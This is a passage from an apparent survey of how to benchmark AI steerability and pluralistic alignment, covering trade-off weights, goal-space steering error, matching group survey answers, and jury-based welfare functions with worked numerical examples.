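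In a trade-off test built from the helpfulness and correctness ratings, a model could ignore the requested weights and still be right on at least 97.3% of pairs, because any positive weights favour the same response in each of those pairs. When the researchers trained Llama 2 on these two objectives, both improved at every weight they tried. They conclude that letting users adjust the balance between such objectives would be a "false choice". Brevity did trade off against helpfulness, so letting users adjust that balance would be useful.

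Objectives can also appear to conflict because of how they are measured. On UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, training appeared to lower honesty and truthfulness at every weight. Much of this apparent drop came from long, repetitive responses, and the scores rose when the researchers limited repetition.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately creates conflicts, but it tests models that judge responses, not models that write them. Its 288 user profiles combine 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and long or short. With 24 conversations, four style families and six kinds of comparison, the profiles produce 288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 pairs of responses. Six reward models and LLM judges had to choose the response each user would prefer.

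With a full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, the best judge was right less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant facts, accuracy was above 99%. Part of that gap arises because the researchers kept only conversations where GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given just the relevant facts. The gap still suggests that judges have trouble finding what matters in a long profile, even when they can apply it once they find it.

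The comparisons most relevant to trade-offs set values against style. One response takes the stance the user favours in a style they dislike, and the other does the reverse. The tester can tell the judge to put values first or style first, or give no instruction. Without an instruction, the six judges chose the response with the preferred style about 33 percentage points more often on average. Ghate and colleagues count the response with the preferred values as correct in this case, but if the user hasn't said which matters more, there is no reason to call either choice wrong. The conditions with a stated priority test steering more fairly, although they cover only the two extremes.

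In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 50 clinical dilemmas, each a trade-off between two medically reasonable options. Labels show whether each option promotes, violates or doesn't affect each of four values: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. Neither option is better on every value. In one case, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily protects them from harm but violates their autonomy.

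The researchers infer a model's weights from its choices. They code the labels as +1, 0 and −1 and subtract one option's codes from the other's. They then multiply each difference by a weight and add the results to get the log-odds of choosing the first option. Suppose the first option promotes autonomy and violates the patient's interest, and the second does the opposite. The differences are +2 for autonomy and −2 for the patient's interest. If a model's weights are 1.0 for autonomy and 0.5 for the patient's interest, the log-odds are 1.0 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.0, so the model would choose the first option 73% of the time.

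The researchers rescaled the weights to add up to 100%. Autonomy then had 43.7% of the weight for a panel of 25 US physicians, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for four of the twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. The exact weights are uncertain. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the full order of the four values stayed the same for only two of the twelve models.

Chandak and colleagues write that their benchmark satisfies all three of the 2024 designs, including trade-off steerability. The benchmark measures the balance a model strikes by default, but they never asked a model to adopt a different one, and they list such experiments as future work.

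### Which kind of request do users want?

Weights suit qualities that everyone wants more of but can't maximize all at once. If a more accurate answer takes longer, a researcher and an emergency dispatcher may weigh speed and accuracy differently, but neither would object to an answer that was both faster and more accurate.

A target suits qualities where more is not always better. A teacher writing for nine-year-olds wants text at their reading level, and both easier and harder text would be worse. Of the attributes rated in HelpSteer2, complexity and verbosity are like this, but correctness is not. Many requests involve both kinds of quality, such as "a summary of about 200 words, as accurate as possible". A benchmark could score responses to that request by deducting points for missing the length and adding points for accuracy, with no upper limit on accuracy.

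Imitation suits tasks where likeness is the goal, such as writing a character in a novel or predicting how a group will answer a survey. It is less suitable for advice, because a perfect imitation would include the group's mistakes. A parent who asks which car seat to buy may like an answer that reflects the outlook of r/Parenting, but would not want it to repeat a common mistake from the forum.

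### Which benchmarks meet the 2024 definition?

Tests of personas and communities measure a property of models that Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism. A trade-off steerable benchmark has to include requests for different balances between objectives.

| Benchmark | What the tester requests | Does it test a requested trade-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic Labs | The opinions of one persona | No |
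| Chen and colleagues | The views of one forum | No |
| Adams and colleagues | Set levels of several attributes | Only where responses fall short of the target |
| Kim and colleagues | Set strengths of one or more values | No, since no request sets priorities |
| Ghate and colleagues | A fit with a user's values and style | Partly, with values first or style first |
| Chandak and colleagues | A choice, with no requested balance | No, but every case is a trade-off |

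A looser reading would admit more of them. The roadmap allows a request to select a single objective, so each persona or forum could count as an objective, requested one at a time. But such a test would cover only the extremes, so a model would get no credit for balancing two forums well. Distance from a profile is also a commensurating function, but if the attributes are objectives, it can penalize a Pareto improvement, as it did with Q.

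Lee and colleagues' experiments with weighted requests fit the definition better than any of the six, although they were designed to compare training methods rather than to serve as a standard benchmark.

Some of the existing data could support a proper test with small changes. Adams and colleagues suggest weighted objectives as future work, and since their method stores a score for each attribute, a tester could replace the distance rule with a weighted sum without running the model again. The tester would have to remove pairs where one response is better on every attribute, because they can't show whether the weights had any effect. The clinical dilemmas already contain no such pairs. A tester could ask a model to give more weight to autonomy, infer its weights again using the same labels, and check whether the weight on autonomy rose.

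## How can one tell whether steering did what was asked?

Suppose a user asks a model to make a text harder to read. The rewrite is harder to read, but also much more formal, which the user didn't want. A test that measures only reading difficulty would count this as a success. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) proposed also measuring such unwanted changes.

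### Splitting the error in two

One method scores each text on several attributes, from 0 to 1, which makes the text a point in a "goal-space". The source text is at *s*, the requested target is at *t*, and the model's output is at *o*. The *steering error* is the distance between target and output, |*t* − *o*|. Because the target sets a level for each attribute rather than a weight, overshooting is as bad as falling short.

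To separate moving the wrong distance from moving in the wrong direction, Chang and colleagues split the error into a part *a* along the line from source to target and a part *b* at right angles to it:

*a* = |(*t* − *o*) · (*t* − *s*)| / |*t* − *s*|

*b* = √(|*t* − *o*|² − *a*²)

They then divide *a* by the distance the user requested and *b* by the distance the text actually moved:

miscalibration = *a* / |*t* − *s*|

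side-effect share = *b* / |*o* − *s*|

In this example, the first attribute is reading difficulty and the second is formality. The source is at (0.2, 0.5), the target is (0.6, 0.5) and the output is at (0.5, 0.8). On the scale that Chang and colleagues use, the user has a text at about US grade 5 and wants grade 9 with no change in formality, but the model produces a much more formal text at grade 8.

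- The target minus the output is (0.1, −0.3), so the steering error is √(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.32.
- The output is 0.1 short of a requested change of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.
- The text moved by (0.3, 0.3), a distance of 0.42, and 0.3 of that was at right angles to the request, so the side-effect share is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71.

The side-effect share is the sine of the angle between the movement the user requested and the movement that occurred. Here that angle is 45 degrees. The share should be read alongside miscalibration, because it can be 0 even when the model fails to do what was asked. A model that returns the text unchanged has no side effects, but its miscalibration is 1. A model that makes the text easier when asked to make it harder, and changes nothing else, also has a side-effect share of 0.

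The side-effect share can also be high when only the requested attributes move, and in the requested directions. Suppose a user asks for an increase of 0.4 in difficulty and 0.1 in formality, and gets 0.4 in both, with no change in any other attribute. The side-effect share is 0.51 because the proportions are wrong.

### What the test found

Chang and colleagues used four attributes that fixed formulas can measure, so that a judge's mistakes wouldn't look like the model's:

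- reading difficulty, from the length of sentences and words
- formality, from the mix of parts of speech (nouns and articles raise it, pronouns and adverbs lower it)
- variety of vocabulary
- length in words

The researchers took 64 source texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps, and paired each with 32 goals, making 2,048 requests. Each goal called for changing three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7. The prompt described these changes in words, using "slightly" for changes under 0.2 and "much" for changes over 0.5. This wording didn't distinguish 0.3 from 0.4, so the researchers grouped targets and outputs into the same bands before scoring. The main prompt also included an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward.

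Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the Llama family, which the researchers studied most closely, had a median steering error of 0.452. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Choosing target levels at random gave 0.770, but that baseline is easy to beat. Returning every text unchanged would give an error equal to the size of the request, which is roughly 0.7 under these sampling rules if we ignore the banding. The newest models tested, such as GPT-4.1, date from spring 2025.

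Larger models were better at judging how much to change, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion version. Side effects hardly improved with size. The family's best median share of movement in unrequested directions was 0.718, for Llama-3.3-70B, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested and actual changes. A random direction in four dimensions would give a median of about 0.92, so the model followed the requests, but loosely. Because each request changed three attributes, some of that 0.718 probably reflects wrong proportions among those three rather than changes to the fourth, which should have stayed the same.

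Llama-3.3-70B's median error was higher when it was asked to raise either reading difficulty or formality and lower the other (0.535) than when it was asked to raise both or lower both (0.404). When asked to raise difficulty alone, the model tended to raise formality too. Difficult texts are often formal, but the two formulas measure different things, and a writer can raise one score without the other.

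### Prompts, repeated attempts and training

More detailed prompts brought the size of the change closer to what was requested. Adding specific editing advice and dropping the warning against other changes cut the 8-billion-parameter model's miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. But side effects stayed severe under every prompt tested.

Best-of-N sampling generates several rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, the small Llama model's median error fell to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with a single attempt. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely did. Each doubling of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031. Choosing the best rewrite also requires the target's exact coordinates, and an ordinary user supplies only words.

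The third remedy was reinforcement learning that penalized steering error. Chang and colleagues tried it in an easier setting, with only two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, requested one at a time. Their results are averages, so they aren't comparable with the medians above.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
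| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full error more than halved it, entirely by reducing miscalibration. The side-effect share rose slightly, but its starting figure was misleadingly low because the untrained model returned the source text word for word in 13% of cases, which counts as no side effects. The trained model no longer did this. The two middle versions show why a benchmark should report both halves of the error. The model trained only to avoid side effects ended up with worse miscalibration than if it had made no changes.

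Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests that changed both attributes, either in the same direction or in opposite directions. They report that training almost eliminated the difference in side effects between the two kinds of request, reducing it from 0.114 to 0.005. Most of this reduction came from worse results on same-direction requests, whose share of side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the share for opposite-direction requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

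Their own examples also show how crude the formulas are. Asked to make a news story much more informal, the trained model filled it with "like" and "totally" and ran the sentences together. The formality score dropped as requested, but the reading level rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6 because the sentences were longer. Few readers would find the chatty version that much harder. The researchers also had Llama-3.1-8B compare originals with rewrites, and its judgments matched the formulas 84% of the time on length, 73% on difficulty and formality, and 67% on vocabulary. Guessing would give about 50%. This check is weak because the judge is a small model, but it gives no reason to treat the formulas as exact.

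### Should the goals be typical?

Chang and colleagues deliberately sampled goals evenly. Logs of real conversations contain many requests for text that is "more formal and longer" and few for text that is "more formal but shorter", so a benchmark built from logs would barely test the second kind. Sampling goals evenly exposes failures on the rarer requests, but it doesn't measure how well a model will serve its actual users.

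The mix of matching and opposed requests can change which model scores better. Suppose model A has an average error of 0.40 on matching requests and 0.54 on opposed ones, and model B has 0.45 on both. With an even mix, B has the lower average error, at 0.45 compared with 0.47 for A. If 90% of real requests are of the matching kind, A has the lower error, at 0.41 compared with 0.45 for B.

When the researchers took source texts as they came, without evening them out, the results were slightly worse, so the poor scores weren't due to a few unusual texts. But the goals in that test were still evenly spread. The researchers also searched two collections of real chats and found requests about all four attributes. Because they searched by keyword, this shows that people make such requests but not how often. Benchmark designers could avoid choosing how common each type of request should be by publishing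 the error for each type, so that readers can apply their own frequencies.

### Tests from 2026

Two newer benchmarks measure whether steering harms the rest of a response, although neither tests a leading model from 2026. Both compare prompting with *internal steering*, which changes the numbers inside a model as it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector linked to the desired behaviour.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, which tests the same request at three levels of detail. For example, the model might have to be more repetitive at the first level, restate each point immediately at the second, and include the exact characters "(i.e.," at the third. A language model grades each response from 0 to 4 for the requested behaviour, for following the user's instructions and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the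 three grades, which a low grade reduces more than it would the ordinary mean. Grades of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2.

On the 2024 model Gemma-2-9B, prompting averaged about 3.1 and stayed near 3 at every level of specificity. The best internal method, RePS, fell from 2.94 at the broadest level to 1.72 at the most specific, and a simpler method fell from 2.76 to 0.07. Stronger internal steering produced more of the requested behaviour, but past a certain point it damaged instruction-following and fluency, so the combined scores were best at moderate strengths. The scores come from a single LLM judge, which Xu and colleagues warn may misjudge the fine-grained requests.

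*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) relies more on automatic checks. One part tests five simple constraints, such as writing in lower case or avoiding commas, and also requires the response to be coherent and answer the question. Prompting succeeded 89.9% to 95.6% of the time on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The best internal method on each model succeeded 28.0% to 39.3% of the time, and none ever produced the required closing sentence, "Hope this helps!". This comparison favours prompting, because the prompted model was given the constraint in its input, while the internally steered one received only the user's question.

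These high scores for prompting are consistent with the side effects that Chang and colleagues found. Leaving out commas is a single yes-or-no constraint, whereas making a text slightly longer, much more formal and less varied requires getting the amount of each change right.

RealControlBench also shows what a successful request can cost. When Cai and colleagues prompted the models to reason more briefly on 500 mathematics problems, all three did, and all three got fewer answers right:

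| Model | Change in reasoning length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −41.5% | 80.6% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −29.6% | 50.6% | 47.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −38.4% | 48.4% | 43.8% |

With 500 problems, the standard error of each drop is up to about 3 points, so none is convincing alone, but all the changes are in the same direction. The best internal compression on Llama shortened reasoning by 22.8% but lowered accuracy much more, to 33.8%.

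Accuracy needs its own column, as in this table, because goal-space, like other target profiles, would count an unrequested gain as an error.

### Is the trade-off real?

If the score on one objective falls whenever a tester asks for more of another, the two may conflict, or the training or the scoring may be at fault. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* gives an example of each. Its results mentioned earlier come from a larger experiment that paired helpfulness with seven other objectives, four from the human-rated HelpSteer and three from UltraFeedback. The researchers trained a separate version of a small 2023 model at each of five or six weights. They trained for verbosity in both directions, so there were eight cases.

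Before this training, they took two measurements that took little compute to predict whether both objectives could improve together. The first was the *conflict rate*, the share of response pairs in which the better response depends on the objective. For the second, the starting model answered 400 prompts, a reward model scored every answer on both objectives, and they calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A low conflict rate and a high correlation both suggest that one model can serve both objectives.

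| Objective paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both clearly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 2.7% | 0.98 | All 5 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 6.7% | 0.91 | All 5 |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| More words (HelpSteer) | 22.6% | −0.16 | 1 of 6 |
| Fewer words (HelpSteer) | 77.4% | 0.16 | None of 6 |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 16.4% | 0.88 | None of 5 |
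| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 18.1% | 0.85 | None of 5 |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 19.2% | 0.81 | None of 5 |

The predictions worked well on HelpSteer but failed on UltraFeedback, despite its high correlations and moderate conflict rates.

The most likely reason is the long, repetitive answers mentioned earlier. The starting model for the honesty pair averaged 234 words per answer, while the trained versions averaged about 790 to 900, and at least 95% of their answers repeated a four-token sequence. The researchers then generated the answers again with a penalty on repetition and a ban on repeating any four-token sequence. Across the UltraFeedback pairs, answers became 59% shorter on average, helpfulness scores rose by 0.14 and scores on the second objective rose by 0.13. For comparison, the starting model scored between about 0.4 and 0.6. HelpSteer answers also became about half as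 long, but their scores barely changed.

With repetition under control, honesty and instruction-following improved alongside helpfulness at every weight, as expected from the measurements. Truthfulness still fell, but by 0.02 to 0.05 instead of 0.10 to 0.18, so most of that apparent trade-off disappeared.

The reward model may have been right to give the repetitive answers low scores. A 900-word answer that keeps repeating itself serves the reader badly, and the new answers differed in wording and content as well as length. The researchers say that only an independent evaluator could distinguish a reward model's bias against repetition from a real improvement in the answers. Either way, the original scores were poor evidence that honesty and helpfulness conflict.

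The training data mattered too. When the researchers discarded longer examples, leaving about a third of the HelpSteer pairs, helpfulness and correctness no longer improved together at every weight. At the three highest weights on helpfulness, both scores fell below the starting model's. A tester who saw only those versions might have blamed the objectives instead of the data.

### What a weight delivers

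The same study also tests helpfulness against harmlessness on a dataset of safety prompts, a harder case where the trade-off is clearer. As the weight on helpfulness rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, the models became more helpful and more harmful. The researchers then trained five more models at the weights in between.

Their published scores show that the labels are unreliable. The model with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness scored 4.47 for helpfulness and 9.86 for harm, while the model with a weight of 0.7 scored 3.54 and 10.58. The 0.6 model is both more helpful and less harmful, so someone who asked for 0.7 would have been better off with it, whatever weights they wanted. The 0.2 model likewise beats the 0.1 model on both scores, and the 0.8 model beats the 0.9 model. The researchers trained each model only once, so these differences may be chance variation between training runs, but a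 user who chose one of the worse models would still be stuck with it.

This also complicates their test of two ways to reach a new weight without training. One uses the existing model with the closest weight, and the other blends the two nearest models. Blending came closer to the directly trained models on harm (an average gap of 1.18, compared with 2.32) and about as close on helpfulness (1.11, compared with 1.06). But a model with a larger gap isn't necessarily worse. At a weight of 0.9, the blend was far more helpful than the directly trained model, 6.81 to 4.75, and only a little more harmful. Comparing scores on each objective is more informative than measuring the distance from a directly trained model, which may itself not have done what was asked.

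### Moving towards a group's real answers

When a model is asked to answer as a particular group, its answers can change a great deal without becoming more like the group's. Wu and Bodhwani propose that steering should count as successful only if it brings the model closer to answers that members of the group have given. Persona tests can't measure this if a language model wrote their answer key.

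Let *P*₀ be the model's answer frequencies without steering, *P*ₛ its frequencies when steered towards group *g*, and *H* the frequencies measured among the group's members. For some measure of distance *D*,

Δ = *D*(*P*₀, *H*) − *D*(*P*ₛ, *H*).

A positive Δ means steering reduced the distance. One simple choice for *D* is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies.

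Suppose 60% of a group support a policy, 30% oppose it and 10% are unsure. Without steering, the model gives these answers 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, a distance of 0.2 from the group's split.

| Steered answers (support, oppose, unsure) | Movement from the unsteered model | Distance from the group | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 55%, 30%, 15% | 0.15 | 0.05 | +0.15 |

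The first version moved more than three times as far as the second, and in the direction the group leans, but it overshot and became a caricature. A test of responsiveness would rank it above the second version, but Δ correctly ranks it below.

Large errors can remain even when Δ is positive. Steering that cuts the distance from 0.5 to 0.4 has the same Δ as steering that cuts it from 0.1 to zero, so a benchmark should report the remaining distance as well. The distance can also be small when the model leaves out a view entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a subgroup's answers split 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

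Wu and Bodhwani recommend several controls. The improvement should persist when testers reword the request; otherwise, the model may be reacting to a particular phrase. Steering shouldn't change unrelated abilities. Testers should also include questions on which the groups barely differ, because a faithful model's answers to these should stay much the same. If steering a model towards older people changes its answers to a question that old and young people answer alike, the model is probably adding a difference that doesn't exist.

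The group's own frequencies are estimates too. If 100 members answered a question and 60% supported the policy, that figure has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want testers to report how many people each subgroup's figures are based on and to account for that uncertainty in the comparison. With only 100 respondents and one question, a Δ of 0.03 could easily result from who happened to answer the survey.

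## How is a model scored against a jury of people?

Survey frequencies record which answers a group gives. They don't record how satisfied its members would be with an answer that a model wrote. A jury-pluralistic benchmark measures that satisfaction in four steps:

1. Choose the jurors.
2. For each question, get every juror's rating of the model's response, either by asking the juror or by predicting the rating.
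3. Combine the ratings of each response with a welfare function.
4. Average the results over the questions.

Sorensen and colleagues represent each juror as a function *j*ᵢ that turns a question *x* and a response *y* into a rating. A welfare function *w* combines the jurors' ratings into the welfare of that response, *w*(*j*₁(*x*, *y*), …, *j*ₙ(*x*, *y*)).

As *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, this is the same as giving each person an objective and then applying a welfare function that trades the objectives off. With one objective per juror, Pareto improvements are rare. If twelve jurors rated two responses independently and without ties, there would be a 99.95% chance that neither response was a Pareto improvement on the other. Real jurors agree more often, but most comparisons still depend on the welfare function.

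### Predicting each juror's rating

The design draws on *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which used a jury to decide whether online comments are toxic. Toxicity classifiers usually learn from the majority's label. In the paper's dataset, five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each of 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", people disagreed 35.9% of the time.

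The model predicts how each person in the pool would rate a new comment, using the text, the person's past ratings and the groups the person belongs to. The operator of a forum specifies who should fill the twelve jury seats, for example six women and six men. The program then draws many juries that match this description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and reports the median of those averages. It can also use different juries for different comment topics, or find the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict.

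On new comments, the juror model's predictions were off from individual ratings by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, was off by 0.90. A version of the juror model given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling differences between individuals in the same group. The standard classifier's average error was also much larger for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), and the juror model nearly closed that gap (0.65 and 0.62).

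Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the original dataset. Using the moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications.

Prediction errors partly cancel in a mean. For 550 groups of ten people who had rated the same comment, the predicted mean was off by only 0.27 points. Errors affect a minimum more. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for each of four jurors, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their real ratings vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their mean is still 0.6 on average, but the lowest rating averages about 0.50, or 0.44 with twelve jurors.

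This can reverse a ranking. If the predictions for a second response are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.55, its predicted minimum is lower than the first response's (0.55 compared with 0.60), but its real minimum is likely to be higher (about 0.55 compared with 0.50). A benchmark that uses predicted ratings should therefore simulate the scatter before taking the minimum, and check some of the results with the jurors themselves.

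### Finding statements that a group can accept

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) used juror functions to choose text that a model had written. They put people in Britain into small groups and asked each person to write an opinion on questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" A language model with 70 billion parameters used these opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might accept.

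A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each statement. It used the question, the statement and that person's written opinion, so it could make predictions for someone who had never rated anything. A welfare function combined the predictions into one score per statement, and the system showed the group the statement with the highest score. The participants rated it from 1 to 7, alongside statements from other methods.

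When the mean was the welfare function, groups preferred the chosen statements more than 70% of the time over statements from models that had only been prompted. In a separate test, participants rated three of the system's statements and the opinions of the other people in their group. They preferred the best statement to the best opinion 65% of the time, although the people who wrote the opinions had not been trying to find common ground. In 40.8% of cases where the group started out divided, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

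The researchers also checked whether the statements fitted the group or were just well written. They left one or two people's opinions out of the input without telling anyone. Those people rated their agreement with the resulting statements 0.47 points lower than the others did on the seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same.

Choosing statements by the mean, the product or the minimum made no reliable difference to their average or lowest ratings. Bakker and colleagues note that choosing by the mean had already raised the lowest rating. The jurors may also have been too similar for the rule to matter. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used juries of 30 simulated people from three historical periods. When the jury mixed the periods, four voting rules agreed on the winning response for only one of three questions, and juries from the separate periods had mostly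 agreed with each other on that question.

A later system, the Habermas Machine, revised its statements after participants criticised them. According to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the study's 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Both projects used welfare or agreement to improve a model's output. A benchmark would use the same ratings to compare models, and a few datasets now have the ratings needed to do this.

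### From the mean to the minimum

Sorensen and colleagues adopt the family of welfare functions that Bakker and colleagues used. For ratings *u*₁ to *u*ₙ,

*W* = ((*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*)^(1/(1−α)).

The parameter α ≥ 0 sets how strongly the score favours the less satisfied jurors. At α = 0, the score is the ordinary mean. At α = 1, the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean (the *n*-th root of the product of the ratings) replaces it. As α grows without limit, *W* approaches the lowest rating.

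Suppose three jurors rate response A at 0.9 and the fourth rates it at 0.1, while all four rate response B at 0.6.

| α | Welfare of A | Welfare of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| ∞ (minimum) | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The two responses tie when α is about 0.63. At α = 2, A's score is the reciprocal of the average of 1/0.9, 1/0.9, 1/0.9 and 1/0.1. That average is 3.33, and the dissenting juror's 1/0.1 accounts for three quarters of it.

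Sorensen and colleagues also suggest counting the jurors whose rating is above a threshold, a rule outside this family. With a threshold of 0.5, A satisfies three jurors and B satisfies four. At 0.7, A still satisfies three but B satisfies none. The rule suits decisions where people either accept a result or don't, but a small change in the threshold can change whether a whole jury counts as satisfied.

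### The order of averaging

The 2024 definition computes welfare separately for each question and response. A tester could instead average each juror's ratings over all the questions first, then apply the welfare function to those averages. Here are three models with two jurors and two questions, using the minimum:

| Model | Ratings on question 1 | Ratings on question 2 | Minimum per question, then average | Average per juror, then minimum |
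|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Compromising | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The one-sided model pleases juror 1 and fails juror 2 on every question, while the alternating model fails each juror once. Computing welfare per question gives these two models the same score for any value of α, because every question gets the same pair of ratings and the formula doesn't depend on which juror gave which rating. Averaging each juror's ratings first separates the two models, but it gives the alternating model the same score as the compromising one.

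Economists similarly distinguish welfare *ex post*, measured on the outcomes that occur, from welfare *ex ante*, measured on what each person can expect beforehand. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses the same kind of welfare function to study when an AI tool should ask its user for more information, and it measures welfare ex post.

The better order depends on how people will use the model. If a good answer next week doesn't make up for a harmful one today, as with medical advice, the tester should compute welfare per question. If the jurors are colleagues who will share an assistant for a year, they may accept that each of them will sometimes get an answer they dislike, so each juror's average matters more. For every α in the family, averaging per juror first gives a score at least as high as the other order, and with α = 0 the two are equal. A benchmark can publish both scores, since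 a large gap means that different jurors dislike the answers to different questions.

Wu and Bodhwani want the documentation of any pluralistic dataset to state which unit its makers aggregated and how they recorded disagreement. Without each juror's ratings, nobody can compute the second score later.

### Do jurors' ratings share a scale?

Combining ratings assumes that a 0.6 from one juror means the same as a 0.6 from another. Bakker and colleagues say they made this assumption "for simplicity". Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) explain why it can fail in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person might give only scores from 0 to 10 and another only from 90 to 100.

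How much harm this does depends on the welfare function. Suppose juror 1 uses only the range from 0 to 0.1 and juror 2 only the range from 0.9 to 1.0:

| Response | Juror 1 | Juror 2 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.495 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.530 | 0.07 |
| C, with each juror's range stretched to 0–1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| D, with each juror's range stretched to 0–1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.7 |

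Under the minimum, C wins on the raw ratings, and juror 1 would decide every other comparison too. Under the mean, D wins both before and after stretching, because the two jurors use ranges of equal width and both rate every response. If juror 2 used the whole scale, their opinion would count ten times as much in the mean. If different jurors rated different responses, the mean would mostly reflect who rated each response.

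The reward model of Bakker and colleagues has a related weakness. It was trained on pairs of statements rated by the same person, and adding a constant to all of one person's scores would not change which statement in a pair scores higher. The training therefore determines how much more a person likes one statement than another, but not the overall level of that person's scores, which the minimum across people depends on.

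The geometric mean has a different problem in that it depends on where zero falls on the scale. If we relabel the scale from 0–1 to 1–5, A's ratings become 4.6, 4.6, 4.6 and 1.4, and B's all become 3.4. A now wins on the geometric mean, by 3.42 to 3.40, even though the jurors' opinions are the same.

Coarse scales add errors even with one rater. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding can reverse a preference. For example, a rater might value both outputs of one system at 2.0 and the two outputs of another at 1.1 and 2.1, but round up to whole points. The second system then gets a higher average rating than the first (2.5 versus 2.0), although the rater values its outputs less (1.6 on average).

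One option is to rescale each juror's scores to the same range, but this assumes that every juror's best and worst responses are equally good and equally bad for them. Someone with a lot at stake would then count the same as someone who hardly cares. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales and reference examples of the best and worst possible output, so that all raters share the same endpoints. They think this can work for translation but not for open-ended writing, where good outputs are too varied. Shared endpoints would be even harder to set for a political question, because one juror's best answer may be another's worst.

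Another option is to avoid comparing levels between people. Each juror can say which of two models they prefer, or how likely they are to prefer one of them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried the second approach on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. Earlier research had given them five orderings to expect, and the method recovered all five, while averaging five-point ratings recovered two. However, a juror who gives a probability of 0.9 could have either a mild preference or a strong one. The threshold rule is a compromise, since jurors only have to mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable".

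### Majorities and extreme ratings

Under the mean, three satisfied jurors can outweigh one who is badly served, as they do with response A. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) makes the general point that the mean treats a world where half the people have welfare 1 and the rest have 0 as no worse than one where everybody has 0.5.

One remedy is to raise α, and another is to change the jury. If a second seat went to someone who rates both responses as the dissenter does, A's mean would fall to 0.50 and B would win, so the choice of jury matters as much as the choice of welfare function. A third remedy is to publish each juror's average to show whether the same people lose every time, because belonging to a group that loses every question is much harder to accept than losing one in four.

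Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a mean is open to "fanatical influence", where a few people with extreme ratings sway the result. A bounded scale limits this. If ratings run from 0 to 1, one juror can move the mean by at most 0.25 on a jury of four and about 0.08 on a jury of twelve. Scores from a reward model may be unbounded. If three jurors' predicted scores are 2 and the fourth's is −10, the mean is −1. A benchmark that uses predicted scores should therefore convert them to a bounded scale before averaging them.

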